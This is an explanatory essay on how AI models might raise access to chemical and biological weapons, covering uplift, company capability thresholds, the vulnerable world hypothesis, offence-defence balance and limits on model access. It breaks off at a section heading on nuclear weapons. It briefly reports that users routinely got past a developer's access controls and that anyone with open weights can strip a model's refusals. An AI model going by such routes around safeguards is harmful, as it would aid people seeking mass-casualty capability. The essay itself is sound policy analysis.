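# Dual-use capability thresholds: AI and access to mass-casualty weapons

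## What is the worry about AI and mass-casualty weapons?

A mass-casualty weapon can kill or injure very large numbers of people in a single attack. Specialists usually group these weapons as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). Few people have ever had the means to make one, partly because the materials and equipment are hard to get and partly because the work requires expertise. The people who could do it had usually trained for years or belonged to a state programme.

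Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may make a lack of expertise less of a barrier to mass-casualty weapons. They can explain difficult science at whatever level the user needs, combine material from many fields, and help a user work out why an attempt failed. People once needed a trained colleague for that kind of help. The worry is that a model able to answer like an expert will help anyone who asks, including the few people who want to do great harm.

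Many specialists now share this worry. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed more than 100 national security experts. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that 70% of them believed AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the main danger as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled groups and states. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum of scientists from several countries, issued a similar warning in April 2026, which *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites as an expert consensus.

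Surveys and joint statements record what experts believe, but the evidence behind those beliefs is less settled. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) found substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall level of biological and chemical risk. Some experts cited in the report argue that a beginner would still face serious obstacles in getting equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complex procedures. Much of the disagreement is about what exactly a model adds, and the field has developed a few terms for discussing this.

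### Uplift, baselines and other shared terms

Nearly all the biology and chemistry at issue here is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The knowledge that helps a researcher develop a vaccine can also help someone who wants to spread a disease, and it is hard to tell from a request what the person intends. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed that it had disrupted five cases in which users might have been drawing on its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens noted that two of the cases involved researchers who wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses, which scientists also do to understand pandemics. Anthropic took the five cases as evidence that state actors of concern carry on significant dual-use research and routinely get past its access controls, but not as a sign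 of an imminent threat.

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model over what they could do without it. To measure it, evaluators choose a baseline: the resources they assume the person would have without the model, such as a textbook or the internet without AI.

The measured effect of an AI model depends on the baseline, as a harmless example with invented numbers shows. Three hundred people who have never mended a clock are split into three equal groups, and each person tries to get a stopped clock running. In the first group, which has a printed manual, 10 people succeed. In the second, which has the internet, 45 succeed. In the third, which has the internet and an AI model, 55 succeed. Compared with the manual group, the success rate with the model is 45 percentage points higher, or more than five times as high. Compared with the internet group, it is 10 points higher,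 an increase of less than a quarter. Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, so someone could quote the larger figure to alarm the public or the smaller one to reassure it. For a decision about releasing a model today, the internet is the more sensible baseline because people already have it.

They may also have other AI models. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies pose. If a free model from last year already brings the number of mended clocks to 53, a new one that brings it to 55 adds only two. This is a fair way to judge a single release, since withholding the new model would achieve little. It works less well for a series of releases. If five successive models each added four points, every developer could truthfully report a small increase, but the public would end up 20 points above the internet alone.

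Real baselines are harder to establish than the one in the example, partly because they change over time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, one of whom pointed out that the research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and used AI models created in 2022. A measurement of uplift therefore shows only how much one model helped one group of people, compared with the tools available at the time.

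Developers use such measurements to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. Safeguards against misuse include training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what users type and what the model writes, checking the identity of certain users, and protecting the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can alter the model to remove its refusals. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so users can remove the safeguards built into the model.

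A capability threshold describes what a model can do, which is only one part of risk. A very capable model behind strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anybody can modify. Safeguards also burden honest users. When the biology filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flag a question, the system passes it to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) announced changes that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic expected the changes to free up ordinary questions, such as how to interpret a laboratory result or understand a symptom.

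### Knowing, doing and causing mass casualties

In public debate about AI and weapons, people often conflate knowing the relevant facts, being able to carry out the work, and causing deaths on a large scale. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Bengio and colleagues reported that AI systems match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. One study they cite found that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of specialists at diagnosing problems in virology procedures. That study tested answers to questions and did not require anyone to carry out laboratory work.

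Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and find hard to write down. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge that AI might affect very differently. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, like the muscle memory of handling a laboratory instrument, and a chatbot may do little to provide it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that practitioners could put into words but seldom record. "Communal" knowledge spans several specialities, so no single person holds all of it. A model that can draw on many disciplines and tailor its advice might well supply the weak and communal kinds. Sandbrink added that better laboratory robots could in time reduce the need for somatic knowledge as well.

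The old objection that "you can't learn this from a book" is partly right, and how far it holds depends on which kind of skill a person lacks. Developers take it seriously. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on tests and safeguards released with that model, adopts the working hypothesis that laboratory skill, particularly tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main bottlenecks for a novice, so OpenAI's question sets for novice-level help focus there. These tests are still written questions, though, and a model that identifies a fault from a description has shown less than a beginner who fixes it by hand.

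Completing a piece of laboratory work does not by itself produce a weapon, and having a weapon does not guarantee an attack that kills thousands. The outcome depends on resources, organisation and whether the authorities notice in time. The harm from a disease also depends on how fast health services detect it, how easily it passes between people indoors, and whether vaccines or drugs exist. Bengio and colleagues list improvements in all these defences as ways to reduce biological risk, whether or not AI contributes to it.

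The Federation of American Scientists warned policymakers not to be overconfident that AI has put catastrophe within easy reach, or that it has changed nothing. A model can pass an expert examination without giving its users real-world capability. Experiments often fail, but the bottlenecks that exist today may not last.

### Wider access and greater maximum harm

AI could help more people cause the level of harm that experts already can, and it could also raise the worst harm that experts can cause. Sandbrink drew this distinction in 2023 and tied each effect to a type of AI. Language models, which explain and advise, would mainly widen access. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, would mainly raise the ceiling of harm, because most of their users at the time already had the skill to turn a design into something real. The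 grid below follows Sandbrink's, which assumes no safeguards are in place.

| | Without language models | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Without biological design tools** | Only a small number of actors can cause large-scale harm | More people can reach the existing level of harm |
| **With biological design tools** | The most capable actors can cause greater harm than before | More people can reach that greater level of harm |

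Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting divided the problem in the same way, and the summary of their discussion calls the two effects "diffusion" (wider access) and "amplification" (a higher ceiling). The distinction matters in practice because the two effects involve different people. Diffusion concerns novices, who have little or no training in the field and depend on the model for nearly everything, so a refusal may stop them altogether. Amplification concerns trained scientists and state laboratories, who have other tools and may have a plausible professional reason for asking. Refusals aimed at beginners do little to stop them, and refusals strict enough to work would also shut out the scientists the tools are meant to help.

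Sandbrink's pairing of effects with types of tool has held up less well than the distinction itself. Sandbrink allowed for this in the 2023 paper, foreseeing language models that operate design tools for users and design tools good enough to need little laboratory checking. Some of this has since happened. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, a September 2026 product announcement, Anthropic described giving its general language model Claude Mythos 5.1 open-source tools for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step in making many medicines. Outside laboratories tested the designs, and nearly half of them worked across 12 targets, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much such combinations help beginners, and they describe a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or mainly brings in people who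 know very little.

### From academic papers to company policy

In 2022 Urbina and colleagues showed that an AI system built for drug discovery could also generate designs for plausible toxic chemicals, and Sandbrink extended the concern to biology the following year. By then companies had begun to write rules for themselves. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it repeatedly, most recently with version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. A US executive order of 2023 required federally funded researchers to use synthetic DNA that had passed a security screening, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In September 2026 Bettelheim and Owens described federal review of new AI models as still a system of voluntary consultations. The company policies first had visible effects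 in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards because tests had put the model worryingly close to a threshold. None of them had proof that a threshold had been crossed, and OpenAI said when it acted that it lacked definitive evidence.

By late 2026 leading developers were releasing models that they treat as able to give novices real help with known threats, and relying on safeguards to block that help. In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background work towards a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in a similar position the same month, but it treats the model as having reached the lower of its two levels only as a precaution, and says further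 laboratory studies might change that conclusion. Anthropic sells its model under two names. The public can use Claude Fable 5.1, which sends questions about life-science research to less capable models. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser restrictions, and is open only to organisations and individuals that the company has vetted.

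## Why would wider access to expertise raise the risk of catastrophe?

The company thresholds rest on an argument that predates chatbots. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave an early version in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He observed that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and that chemical and biological programmes had tended to be large. He argued that twenty-first-century technologies, including genetics, would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", and added that something that copies itself can keep spreading, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

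Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. For some weapons, the main obstacle is a shortage of expert thought, more than a shortage of rare materials or large plant.
2. AI makes expert thought cheap.
3. Among a large number of people, a few will want to cause mass death.
4. Defences may not improve as fast as the means of attack.

If all four premises hold, attacks become more likely as AI spreads expertise, and with a destructive enough weapon, a few attacks, or even one, would be a catastrophe. Each premise is true only to a degree, which varies by weapon and over time. Because the premises roughly multiply together, the risk stays small if any one of them is very weak.

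A technology is "intelligence-intensive" if expert thought is the main thing its would-be makers lack. Nuclear weapons fit this description poorly, since their essential material is hard to produce even for people who understand the physics. Biology is the usual example, but that label is disputed. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that threat assessments often overrate explicit knowledge and underrate both tacit knowledge and the work of joining many stages of development. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, partly answers this objection in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He worries less about facts a model can recite than about a model guiding a person of average ability through a long process for weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer.

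*Catastrophic AI misuse*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 73% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The survey did not separate how likely respondents thought this was from how bad they thought it would be, so we can infer little about probability from the figure.

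### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and a technology cannot be uninvented.

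Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment illustrates what a black ball might be. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb from that idea turned out to require several kilograms of material that is very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. In that case, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. A ban on nuclear physics would have led students to guess at the reason for it, and scientists abroad would have discovered the method themselves. Governments could not have seized all the glass and batteries. Eventually, extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would have begun destroying cities.

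Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly the present one, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime in advance, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems that require cooperation. People and states also have a wide range of motives, and some, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

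The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still count as a black ball. Bostrom imagines a world in which a team of five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same effort instead let the team release a biological agent able to kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last no more than a few years, because only one team anywhere would have to succeed.

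Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed, since people might change the default condition in time. Bostrom also covers dangers that do not involve lone attackers, such as weapons that give an advantage to whichever state strikes first.

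AI could change the colour of a ball that people have already drawn, without anyone inventing a new weapon. A weapon that only a trained team can make is a grey ball, but it could become a black one if AI let a great many untrained people make it.

### What a thousandfold increase would do

The link between access and risk is a multiplication:

*expected attempts per year = number of people able to try × share of them who would try in a given year*

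The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people could attempt a certain attack, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. That gives 0.001 expected attempts a year, or one every thousand years. Now suppose an AI model raises the number of people with this ability to one million. If the newcomers are as willing as the experts, the expected rate rises to one attempt a year, even though nobody has become more violent.

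Not every attempt succeeds, and the 999,000 newcomers may differ from the 1,000 experts. The table assumes that half of the experts' attempts succeed and varies only the figures for the newcomers.

| Newcomers | Expected attempts | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | One in 1,000 years | One in 2,000 years |
| As willing and as competent as the experts | One a year | One in 2 years |
| 100 times less willing, equally competent | One in about 90 years | One in about 180 years |
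| Equally willing, but only 1 attempt in 100 succeeds | One a year | One in about 95 years |
| 100 times less willing, and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds | One in about 90 years | One in about 1,700 years |
| 10 times more willing, and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds | Ten a year | One in about 10 years |

A thousandfold rise in the number of people able to try is therefore not enough to show how much more frequent successful attacks would become. If the newcomers are much less willing and much less competent, successful attacks become only a fifth more frequent. If they are more willing, successes become 200 times more frequent, even though 99 of every 100 newcomers' attempts fail. Most of the disagreement about the argument is over which row is closest to the truth, and replacing these figures with real ones requires evidence about each term in the calculation.

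The expected number of attacks falls in proportion to the number of people willing to attack, but the risk that civilisation is devastated may not. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from an easily used weapon by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be. It might let one person kill a million people, or a billion, or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be one or could be thousands. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if it brings them below the number needed. A factor of two is about three-tenths of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six powers of ten, halving prevents devastation in roughly 5% to 10% of cases.

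### Has the world been growing more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about an early version of Bostrom's paper, asked for evidence that ever smaller groups can do ever more damage. People in the technology world were warning that guns, germs, planes and computer hacking made this possible, but Hanson had yet to see a data series that showed the trend for any of those harms. The post quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. It also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the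 damage that small actors do.

This is a good objection to anyone who says that the danger has been rising for decades. It is weaker against Bostrom, whose hypothesis concerns a level of technology that humanity may not have reached. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) describes an imaginary planet where fire is unknown because the air puts it out, but where the sand would burn fiercely if anyone learned to light it. Its inhabitants would find no sign of danger in their history until their chemistry had advanced far enough. Nielsen also recalls Admiral William Leahy, a wartime US chief of staff with a good technical education, who was sure, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

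Sandberg's remark about support teams helps to explain why lone attackers have done limited damage, but AI might supply a team's worth of expertise. If this rules out past data as evidence against the hypothesis, it also rules them out as evidence for it, and the case has to rest on evidence about particular weapons and models. Nielsen calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. Nielsen treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range, and thinks that many technology enthusiasts assume the friendly end without examining it.

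### Would the people able to attack want to?

Steven Pinker (2018) argued against alarm in *Enlightenment now*. He reasoned that only some people want to commit mass murder, only some of those could make an effective biological or cyber weapon, only some of their schemes would succeed, and only a tiny fraction of the successes would end civilisation rather than cause a disaster it could survive. The record so far fits this argument. According to the Center for Security Policy Studies' *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Facilitating Access to Biological Threats*, only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years used a biological weapon.

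Pinker's fractions are much the same quantities as those in the invented example, and the argument about AI is that it will increase the fraction of people with the necessary competence. Amodei goes further and suggests that people with the skill may currently be less likely to have murderous intent. Someone able to release a plague today is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose. People with both the skill and the motive are rare enough to become famous. If a "disturbed loner" can get the same skill from a model, the people newly able to attack could be more willing to do so than those who already could, as in the last row of the table.

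Amodei also sets out what he considers the best objection, which he has seldom seen raised. Even if a model could help with a biological attack, violent people may not want to carry one out. Such an attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at chosen victims, and does not suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. It could also take months of patient work, which most disturbed individuals would not manage even with a model to guide them.

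Amodei nevertheless calls this "very flimsy protection". Motives change unpredictably, and ideologically driven terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, have shown that they can prepare for a long time. Even a rare motive has to appear only once. Amodei would bet against an immediate attack once one becomes widely possible, but sees a serious risk across millions of people over a few years.

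The argument that one attack is enough is persuasive for a weapon that could kill millions in a single use. It is weaker for less deadly weapons, where the harm depends on how many people attack and how competently they do it. Neither Pinker nor Amodei estimates the share of people who would try, and the calculation is very sensitive to that number.

### Does the same technology strengthen defence?

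AI can also help the people who design vaccines, watch for outbreaks and repair software. They far outnumber attackers, so some argue that wide access makes everyone safer. The debate is usually framed in terms of the offence-defence balance, meaning the relative advantage of attackers and defenders.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) replies that numbers are not decisive, because attackers have an advantage in timing. A disease can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure, and many viruses still have none. In critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, known software faults can go unrepaired for years because operators cannot interrupt the service or because the developer has gone out of business. A web browser that is updated frequently is much easier to defend, so the balance between offence and defence varies even within computer security.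 The paper concludes that dual-use technology should be spread widely where it favours defence, and restricted where it favours offence and the possible harm is catastrophic.

Amodei sees a similar asymmetry in biology. A biological agent spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly on a huge scale. Better public-health defences might eventually shift the advantage to defence. Amodei is more hopeful about computer security, where investment might let defenders keep up. There is little direct evidence. On biosecurity, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study, which suggests that offence currently has the advantage and that AI may increase it.

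The balance can change. Nielsen calls simple, hugely destructive methods "recipes for ruin" and points out that whether such a recipe exists depends partly on the state of the world. Whether a given molecule could start a pandemic, for example, depends on how well people's immune systems can respond to it. Defensive work can therefore remove a vulnerability as well as limit the damage. By the same logic, Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first or soon after. The order matters even if people will eventually develop everything that can be developed.

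How much defence can reduce the risk is disputed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic because defence would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. Threats of retaliation cannot make up for gaps in defence, because they do not deter someone who is ready to die. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues for setting aside the question of whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, since the right policy is to shift the balance towards defence in either case. That is sensible advice for someone funding research, but a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights still needs to know which side would benefit more, because it cannot undo the decision.

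### The price of watching everyone

If defence and deterrence both fail, the remaining option is to stop attackers before they act. Bostrom rules out the alternatives because a general halt to technological development would itself be a catastrophe, and changing people's motives does not help if one remaining person can do the damage. That leaves policing good enough to catch nearly every plot in advance, and global governance strong enough to deal with states that refuse to do their part.

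Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send police. He gives the tag an Orwellian name, "freedom tag", as a reminder of how else a government could use it. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

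Bostrom accepts the objection that a government able to prevent every attack could also prevent every protest. Despots could protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views, and people who knew that someone was always listening might grow timid and conventional. If a bad ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that things could be better. Even a system built in advance but kept switched off would be dangerous, because a later government could switch it on.

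Bostrom argues for considering it anyway mainly because such a system would take years to build, while the warning might come only days or hours before it was needed. Technical design could reduce the danger, for example by requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can see the recordings. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, but he says this reason for surveillance grows stronger roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

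Hanson objected that the paper says little about the drawbacks of stronger government. Bostrom had passed over them as already well known, but Hanson thought that anyone looking for new advantages of stronger government should look equally hard for new dangers. He also feared that extreme scenarios would lead to bad policy. There are extreme scenarios on the other side too, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that open, aggressive research should continue forever, but wants a replacement that keeps most of the benefits of a liberal society.

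### Limiting who gets powerful models

Most proposals stop well short of universal surveillance. Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and stricter customer checks by biotechnology suppliers. For AI, Hendrycks and colleagues borrow from the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They want governments to track advanced AI chips, developers to protect model weights from theft, and companies to have incentives to detect and block malicious use. 80,000 Hours lists licences for the most advanced systems, legal liability for foreseeable harm, and international agreements. Nielsen raises the possibility of taxing AI companies for the harms their models cause, including harms from models they release openly.

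Amodei wants legislation partly because voluntary safeguards are unstable. Anthropic's filters for biological-weapons content account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models, and a competitor can save that money by not filtering. Amodei would start with laws that require companies to disclose their risks and safety practices, then add stricter rules as the evidence becomes clearer.

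The main objection to all such limits is that they leave a very powerful technology in few hands. Hendrycks and colleagues describe opponents who say that controls on chips would concentrate power and could even lead to a single world government. They reject these opponents' hands-off strategy as neither credible nor coherent, but people can worry about concentrated power without favouring that strategy. In the same essay where he warns of lone attackers, Amodei writes that people should probably worry substantially more about large, established actors using AI to seize or keep power. He names the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, then other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, which he concedes is awkward to say as the head of one. Mass surveillance is among the tools of repression he fears, so using it to stop lone attackers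 could help these larger actors seize or keep power.

Withholding a model also achieves less if dangerous people will soon have something similar. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this mathematically, assuming that adversaries acquire a withheld capability at a rate λ and that harm counts for less the later it comes, at a discount rate ρ. Withholding then leaves a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the harm that adversaries would have done after an open release. In an invented example where ρ is 5% a year, withholding prevents half of the discounted harm if adversaries would need about 20 years to catch up (λ = 0.05), but only about 9% if they would need about two years (λ = 0.5). Restrictions can also keep the capability from defenders, so open release can become the better choice if adversaries would catch up quickly enough.

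Opportunistic misuse is separate from these adversaries in the model. If such misuse is severe enough, or if being unable to recall a release is harmful enough, restricting access remains better however fast adversaries catch up. Large enough benefits from open access can have the opposite effect. Withholding therefore makes most sense against people who could not get the capability any other way, such as the lone attacker in Amodei's essay, and least sense against a state that is about to build its own.

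## Which weapons are named, and why do biological ones come first?

Six large AI developers have published policies that list the dangers they watch for in their models: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and a similar framework from xAI (2026). All six cover chemical and biological weapons, but they differ over nuclear and radiological ones.

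| Developer | Chemical and biological | Nuclear and radiological |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tracked, with biological tests standing in for both | Under study, not yet tracked |
| Anthropic | Tracked | No threshold |
| Google | Tracked | Tracked, under the same level as the other two |
| Meta | Tracked | Not among its three risk areas |
| xAI | Tracked | Tracked, as part of a single CBRN category |
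| Microsoft | Tracked | Tracked |

The risks each company lists in the table do not always match what it tests. Google defines one level for all four classes, so if it announced that a model had reached that level, readers would not know which kind of weapon was the problem. A company may also address a subject for which it has no threshold, since Anthropic limits its policy to the catastrophic risks it gives the highest priority. The lists also change. OpenAI is preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), though the immediate cause was a computer security incident.

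OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can measure the AI's ability and trace a plausible route from that ability to severe harm. The harm must also have been impossible with the tools available around 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to repair. Meta uses almost the same criteria, but it requires scenarios that it can simulate and has no separate requirement that the ability be measurable.

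Some of these requirements concern what evaluators can study and have little to do with how deadly a weapon is. A weapon may be missing from a policy because nobody outside government can test for it, or because nobody has thought of it yet. Biological weapons meet every requirement well, which is partly why they come first.

### Why biology leads

Skilled people are usually thought to be the scarce input for a biological weapon. Anthropic judges scarce human expertise to be the main barrier to novel chemical and biological weapons. In its example, a team that already has millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities would still need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists in the world. A model that could stand in for that specialist would remove the barrier.

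Physical controls are harder to apply to biological weapons than to nuclear ones, because hospitals, universities, drug companies and farms use much of the same equipment and material. A government could not license biological supplies as strictly as nuclear material without halting much of medicine. Checks on particular orders are possible, but more of the protection has to come from the difficulty of the work itself, and AI may reduce that difficulty.

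Some biological agents also spread by themselves. The usual measure is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, called the reproduction number, *R*. If *R* stays the same, then after *n* rounds of infection an outbreak that began with *C* cases has produced

*C × (1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ)* cases in total.

If an outbreak begins with 100 cases and *R* is 0.8, each round of infection is smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out after about 500 cases. If *R* is 2, ten rounds produce more than 200,000 cases. The formula overstates the later rounds because real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour. Even so, the size of the original release is a poor guide to the final toll of a contagious disease, whereas the harm from a poison or a bomb is limited by how much of it someone makes. The amount also matters for the many biological agents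 that do not pass easily between people.

By the same arithmetic, if *R* is 2, a response that comes three rounds late faces eight times as many new cases per round. Google considers the difficulty of defence when it recommends how well companies should protect the weights of dangerous models. It argues that leaking a model that could help with CBRN weapons could be highly damaging, because defences against some of these threats are hard to build. For models that could help with cyberattacks, it expects automated defence and changes in people's behaviour to reduce some of the harm. It still recommends the same level of security for both, partly because the people whom a model would help most with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be able to steal the model.

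The worst case OpenAI describes is a new agent that is both very lethal and easily transmitted. OpenAI believes such an agent could cause millions of deaths and that society would have few safeguards available.

The policies put biological weapons first because they could do the most harm in a worst-case attack, and because a model's knowledge of biology is fairly easy to test. This ranking does not mean that biological attacks are likely, and they have been very rare so far.

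### Chemical weapons and a warning from drug discovery

All six policies name chemical weapons alongside biological ones but give them less attention. A toxic chemical does not reproduce, so killing more people requires making and spreading more of it. International law bans chemical weapons, and many of the materials that could be used to make them are regulated. A model could supply some of the missing chemistry expertise but not the materials.

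OpenAI promises safeguards against both biological and chemical threats. It prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. This is a sensible use of limited testing time if models' skills in the two fields improve together. But a model that improved much faster in chemistry than in biology could cross the threshold without the tests detecting it. The public also learns less about chemical risk than the shared category name suggests.

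How much chemical weapons matter depends on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with new laws, includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths in one incident. A chemical attack could meet the second threshold much more easily than the first. At the other extreme, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. It formally includes chemical weapons, but it is hard to see how something that cannot spread by itself would do that much harm. At this level, Meta's category for weapons with new capabilities covers only biological ones.

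The best-known evidence about AI and chemical weapons is a 2022 study by Urbina and colleagues, published before ChatGPT was released. The researchers worked at a small company that used AI to look for medicines. Drug developers try to predict which molecules will be toxic so they can discard them. An invitation to a conference on the security implications of new science led the team to ask what would happen if someone wanted the toxic molecules instead. They tried it on a computer as a thought exercise, and the software readily generated large numbers of molecules that it predicted would be highly poisonous.

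The study mattered because the ability to recognise poisons is both useful and dangerous. Software without it is of little use for finding safe medicines, so a developer cannot simply remove the knowledge. The researchers also admitted that they had given little thought to misuse in years of doing this work. They made none of the molecules their software predicted, and a person who wanted a weapon would still have needed the materials, the equipment and a skilled chemist. The study is good evidence that a tool for designing medicines can also design weapons, but it does not measure how much AI helps an attacker.

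### Language models and biological design tools

The software in that study was a specialised scientific model, not a chatbot. The best-known model of this kind in biology is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Anyone who can write a question can use a general language model, but a biological design tool produces predictions or designs that mean little to a layperson. This difference was the basis for Sandbrink's distinction between AI that widens access and AI that raises the ceiling of harm.

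AI agents have made this division less clear. An agent is a language model that can write and run computer code and carry out long tasks with many steps. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, 2026), published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cites evidence that agents can now operate biological design tools themselves. In 2023, other researchers showed that GPT-4 could give a person step-by-step instructions for using protein design tools, but the person still had to follow them. An agent can do some of that work for the user, so people who lack the skill to run a tool may still benefit from it.

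The same agents help experts generate and test many more designs than they could by hand. One system cited by Righetti and colleagues combined several design tools without human direction and produced working nanobodies, which are small proteins related to antibodies. In other early projects, AI has chosen the experiments and people have carried them out in the laboratory. If laboratories become more automated, models could learn directly from the results. The design tools are improving too, and the computing power used to train the leading ones is growing two- to fourfold each year, or 8- to 64-fold over three years.

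These examples from legitimate research show that an agent can do computer work that used to require a specialist, but not that a novice would know which design to ask for, recognise a bad one, or be able to make it. For that reason, Righetti and colleagues want governments to invest in physical checks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which still apply when an agent has done the computer work. They also urge the companies that build agents to test privately what their models can do with biological tools.

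Meta's policy still follows the older division fairly closely. For people with low or moderate skill, its scenarios give scientific knowledge and the ability to explain it to a non-expert as examples of worrying abilities. The use of biological design tools appears only in scenarios with highly skilled groups. Meta does not claim that its examples are complete, but if agents keep making the tools easier to use, the tools will also belong in the scenarios for less skilled people.

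### Why nuclear weapons are a different case

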